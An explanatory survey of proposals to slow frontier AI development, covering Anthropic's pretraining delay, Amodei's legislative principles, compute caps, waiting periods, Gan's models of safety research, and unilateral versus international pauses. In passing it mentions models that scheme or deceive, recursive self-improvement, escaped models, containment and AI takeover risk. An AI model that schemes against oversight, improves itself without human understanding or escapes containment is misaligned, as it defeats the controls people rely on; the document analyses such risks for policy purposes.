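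Anthropic has shown that it will accept some delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed the pretraining of an upcoming model to improve its security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the delay at six weeks. Because other research continued, he estimates from his model that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will postpone training to improve security when it already has a fix in mind, but stopping because no fix exists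 would be a much harder decision.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not believe that people are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, safe AI is possible, but only on a much slower schedule than the present one, and the promise does not apply.

Amodei's proposed law would take the final decision away from companies. The government could use a defined administrative process to block the release, internal use or training of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with this, because the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials could not avoid contested judgments, but he still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. An official would have no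 better evidence about the research model than the company's auditors did, but would lose no revenue by leaving it switched off.

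## Limits on pace and pauses that depend on rivals

Pacing rules delay AI development without requiring a company to show that any particular model is safe. Officials can enforce them by counting chips and days, even if they can't tell whether a model is aligned. For example, if a law lets a company use at most 15 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, an auditor has to check how the company uses its chips, not whether a model is scheming.

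A limit on pace can therefore constrain developers even if nobody ever learns to assure alignment. But it applies equally to safe and dangerous models, and it only postpones a catastrophe unless people use the extra time to make one less likely. A company that slows down may also lose its lead if its competitors do not slow down too.

### From an open letter to principles for a law

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. Amodei took up the idea in September. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, and he compares studying such behaviour in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in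 ways that researchers can learn from, so he expects extra time to be useful now.

His September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which resembles how bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Embedded evaluators make it easier to check whether a company that promised to slow down has done so, though they do not slow development by themselves. The second step needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

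In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
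5. The law paces the frontier, which for Amodei means giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models.

Only the speed limit clearly works without requiring anyone to judge safety. Amodei would rather slow AI by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety than by capping research compute. Lifland disagrees. Someone would have to judge whether the safety improvements are sufficient, so Westover's objection to safety cases also applies to Amodei's approach.

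Amodei wants a federal law to serve mainly as a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, and with Amodei's view that liability alone is not enough.

According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same autumn, "advocated" industry-wide steps similar to this programme's embedded evaluators. Companies can legally decline to follow that recommendation, so it is weaker than the legal duty he is asking Congress to create.

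### Caps on research compute

The most detailed proposal for a cap is the AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from capability research.

A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what kind of chip. It would convert chip hours to a common unit, since a new chip can do far more in an hour than an old one. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Training a stronger model counts, as do generating data for it and running the coding agents that help build it. Finally, the company would publish the totals. Larsen and Dean give the example of an invented company that reduces capability research to about a fifth of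 its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company under a cap can keep its chips running and recover some of the cost of slowing down by selling more of its existing products. This makes a cap easier to accept than a halt, as long as there is enough demand for those extra sales.

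Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute reduces it by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to the level before the cap after just over two doublings, or about 13 months. It then keeps growing, about a year behind where it would have been. If compute grew more slowly, the delay would be longer.

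The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capability research. A team that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably is working on safety, but it may also produce a better product. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit many cases are borderline. They also count customer conversations that a company later uses for training. Otherwise, it could obtain training data from its ordinary business without using any of its allowance.

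An auditor also has to find all the chips. A company could obey the cap in its declared data centres and do extra research elsewhere, which is why Larsen and Dean think almost every pacing proposal needs audited disclosure. Unlike the perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed, a cap covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But it does not stop researchers from finding better methods, and a company that learns to do twice as much with each chip has in effect doubled its allowance.

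Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

### Waiting periods and delayed training

Amodei suggests that a company that develops a model with significantly greater capabilities should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend this waiting period substantially.

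Suppose a company finishes a much better model in March and has to wait 90 days before using it. Its researchers keep working with the previous model until June, so the new model starts to speed up their research three months late, and its successor also arrives later. The delay can grow with each generation, because each model becomes available late for building the next one. The total delay is still much shorter than the sum of the waiting periods, because people and older models keep working in the meantime.

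Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate the effect. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He calls the assumption about small improvements generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might release ten small improvements without any of them triggering a wait.

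Anthropic's own 14-day period is an experiment. Lifland estimates that if it lasted throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. He considers this useful, partly as practice. How much the rule slows Anthropic depends on what it did before. If its researchers normally spent ten days testing a new model before using it to build the next one, the rule would add only four days.

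Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from an AI it cannot stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. The rule would then delay that AI by 84 days (6 × 14). This is about three times Lifland's estimate for the later milestone, because Häggström deliberately makes assumptions that favour Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors must do the same.

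Anthropic's third measure is to delay its next pretraining run from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

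Lifland's estimate of only two or three days takes into account the research that Anthropic's staff can do in the meantime, such as running experiments, improving existing models and preparing a better run for January. The delay may still be worthwhile for security, since no one can steal the model before it exists.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
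| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Lasts throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, not from measurement, and Lifland stresses that his figures for the longer waiting period are medians of very wide ranges. The ordering is more credible than the exact numbers because a cap reduces an input to all capability research, whereas a delayed run affects only one project.

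Outsiders cannot easily confirm even the six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Audited disclosures would be better evidence, because they would show whether compute had moved out of capability research in November.

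### Paying for safety research

A company can also use more of its compute for safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI models advance from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, while its total compute doubles every six months.

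Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the danger into two parts. One comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it grows every month. The other comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, so it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers for all later models.

In the main result, the company diverts extra compute from serving customers to safety and spends relatively more of it early, when the knowledge can protect more of what follows. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, but no model arrives later. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, this reduces it to 51 percent; if it is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

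The two results are more similar than they look. A cumulative hazard H, the sum of the danger over time, gives a probability of catastrophe of

1 − e^(−H).

The extra safety research roughly halves the cumulative hazard H in both cases. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 as the probability drops from 75 to 51 percent, and from 0.29 to 0.15 as it drops from 25 to 14 percent.

Gan also lets the company take compute from capability research, which delays later models but gives safety researchers more time. For the same harm to customers, this improves the result by less than one percentage point. But if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking safety compute from it harms customers less than taking it from the compute that serves them, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan notes that one frontier company spent at least 73 percent of its 2026 compute budget on things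 other than serving paying customers. In the model, a company like that does better to take compute from capability research, as Larsen and Dean propose.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a more drastic plan, in which the company waits for its compute to grow and then advances with a smaller share of it, leaving the rest for safety. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent at one assumed level of research productivity. But customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it over two. A company would struggle to survive two years like that unless its competitors were under the same rule.

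All these figures depend on the model's assumption about how well safety research works. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how Gan chose this value in a closely related version of the model. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of safety cases could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause has the same effect. With this setting, a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64 percent of the hazard from every later model. Someone who doubts that alignment research is anywhere near this productive has no reason to accept the 51 percent figure.

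### Stopping alone

The argument about stopping without waiting for rivals became heated in the autumn. Alexander, a well-known writer on AI risk, used the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that companies and countries worried about alignment should stop even if others continue, and that their employees should quit. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Alexander's case against this view.

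Alexander divides plans into Plan A, which is to work towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else, including a race that careful companies try to win. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he expects many of the good outcomes to come from Plan C. Nobody will be left to carry out Plan C if the careful companies and their staff have already left the field.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the later stages of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In this plan, the careful companies build up as large a lead as they can and stop together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They then focus on making one system safe and release it just before less careful competitors catch up.

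The plan depends on the leading company having a long enough lead to solve alignment at the end. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the leader has only those months. Several careful companies could gain more time by pausing together, but only until the most advanced of the other companies caught up. Alexander accepts that they may not agree to a joint pause.

Buterin's main objection is moral. Anyone, including people who are wrong about their own virtue, can justify a plan to get ahead by saying that their own side can be trusted. He considers Plan C functionally the same as the openly nationalist argument that America must dominate AI, though wiser in tone. If a Chinese company reasoned the same way about American companies, both sides would race, each believing it was the careful one.

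Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander's first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But he doesn't think a country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, even if it would prefer that nobody had any. Pace thinks this comparison misses what makes AI dangerous. In his version, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons kills everyone, and one country races to acquire them to stop another from threatening the world. Pace asks whether people should reward that country or punish both. The answer depends largely on whether the careful side could control what it builds. If a superintelligent AI would be as dangerous in careful hands as in careless ones, there is little point in the careful side getting it first.

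Irving argues that Alexander's case against unilateral pauses addresses an unnecessarily weak form of them, and fails against a pause that a company ends if others do not follow. The company can define such a pause to suit its own teams and later adapt the definition with other companies and governments, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition before anyone stops.

The option to resume makes a great difference to the risk involved. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that a careful company might have about an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it leads, compared with about 60 percent if someone else does. Suppose a general pause would raise the chance to 95 percent, and let q be the probability that others follow a company that stops. Stopping for good is then better than racing if

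95q + 60(1 − q) > 80,

which requires q to be above 57 percent. If the company would resume after a few months, having lost enough of its lead to lower the chance from 80 to 78 percent, 78 replaces 60 in the formula. The pause is then worth trying if q is above about 12 percent.

Irving's version is therefore a much easier risk for a company to take. The company still has to decide when its rivals have failed to follow, and their response may be ambiguous, such as delaying a run for six weeks. Audited disclosures would help, because the company could then agree in advance to resume if the share of compute its rivals use for capability research had not fallen below, say, 20 percent within three months.

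Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C may be necessary and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that encouraging people to stop damages the plan's chances as much as Alexander believes, because resignations can draw attention to the danger and racing uses up time. An extreme campaign that removed every cautious person from the industry could do harm, but a few departures or a pause of a few months might help both plans.

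### How much a leader can afford to slow down

A rival that is six months behind may need more than six months to catch up with a leader that stops. In Gan's model of competing countries, a follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy and has to rely on its own research, so it takes 12 months to catch up. This supports a short pause, although Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario and did not measure them. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

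Gan finds that waiting periods and ceilings on monthly risk can make a leading country safer but increase the danger to the world. Both slow the leader mostly towards the end, when models are already very capable, so the follower can catch up and two countries have dangerous AI instead of one. Rules that reserve compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. If a rival is racing, this is another reason to prefer the AI Futures Project's cap to Amodei's waiting period.

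Even given this result, the leader may sometimes be right to wait. The leader can also slow the follower, for example by protecting its research from theft or restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three American bills on chips and believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But according to StanislavKrym, Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that length would cover several of the delays in the table, but not the many years of slower development that Lifland thinks would make the risk very small.

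### Agreements between countries

A longer slowdown therefore needs an agreement between the United States and China. One proposal is Plan A, part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. Gan summarises it as an agreement in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, a pause in 2035 once AI reaches the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited facilities, and research is open to inspection.

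The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could still use safe existing AI. MIRI acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

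Lifland would like American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate an agreement like Plan A or MIRI's. If that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. This is close to Irving's conditional pause, but between countries rather than companies. Amodei puts international coordination last among his three steps, though he welcomed the White House's moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may build some trust, but it does not restrict development.

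In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks that people should at least build the ability to slow AI if stronger evidence shows that this is necessary. He takes anyone who admits that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but opposes every way of doing so, to be saying that in such a case "our plan is to die". He sees some hope in the concentrated supply chain for AI chips, because whoever controls it can limit how much compute others get.

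He is much less confident that an international agreement would work well. Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a new algorithm, so algorithms may keep improving during a pause, making a small number of hidden chips increasingly useful. Approving new development is also harder than stopping it, because an international body that had to certify a model might need to see secrets that its developer wants to keep from other countries. An agreement could concentrate too much power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. If the restrictions ended suddenly, society might also have to absorb years of progress at once.

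Growing computing power creates a similar problem, which Gan has tried to measure. If two countries agree to pause but keep adding chips, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can advance faster than it could have at the start, leaving the other less time to respond. Each country must therefore pay for more monitoring to deter cheating as computing power grows. At some point, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

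In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After two years, the catch-up time is 5.7 months.

| Conditions | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 months |
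| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never does |

None of these is close to the five-year pause in Plan A. Plan A could still work, since the values are illustrative and the countries could combine several improvements. Limiting the growth of compute would also give them more time. But the model leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which could make monitoring a greater burden than the example assumes. In the model, the countries may also never cooperate, because racing is still a stable outcome if each expects the other to race.

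### The value of a delay if assurance never comes

In Gan's model, slowing down raises the risk of catastrophe if people learn nothing from safety research. The danger from training stronger models stays the same because the company still advances through the same capabilities, but the danger from using them increases because the company spends longer at each level. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, with half of the cumulative hazard coming from each source. If development takes twice as long at every level, the cumulative hazard rises by half, from 1.39 to 2.08, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent.

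This is a strong reason to slow down before models become dangerous rather than after. Time spent with a model too weak to cause a catastrophe adds little to the total risk. A company that pauses while a dangerous model is in everyday use still takes a risk every month, unless it also withdraws or contains the model.

Delaying superintelligence gives people more time to live even if it does nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, and its launch is postponed by a year. On average, 8 billion people gain half a year each, or 4 billion years in total. But about 62 million people die of other causes during that year, and superintelligence would have saved an expected 31 million of them. The delay is worthwhile if those 31 million would have lived less than about 130 more years each. At 20 years each, the delay loses about 0.6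 billion years, and at the 1,400 that Bostrom assumes, it loses about 43 billion. This calculation covers only people alive now, and a one-year delay does little for future generations if the catastrophe still happens.

People can also use the time for work other than alignment. Software companies can repair flaws that an escaped model might exploit, and engineers can improve the containment of untrusted models. Governments can develop the monitoring that Gan's agreement needs, and possibly make it cheap enough for the agreement to last. None of this requires knowing a model's goals. But defences that work against one generation of models may fail against the next, so their value depends on how far capability advances during the delay.

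A limit on pace slows that advance but does not stop it. If nobody can assure alignment above a certain level of capability, models that are 30 points below that level and gain 15 points a year will reach it in two years, or in four at half the speed. A country that still cannot assure alignment by then must either stop there or accept the risk, and a rule that only limits speed does not determine which.
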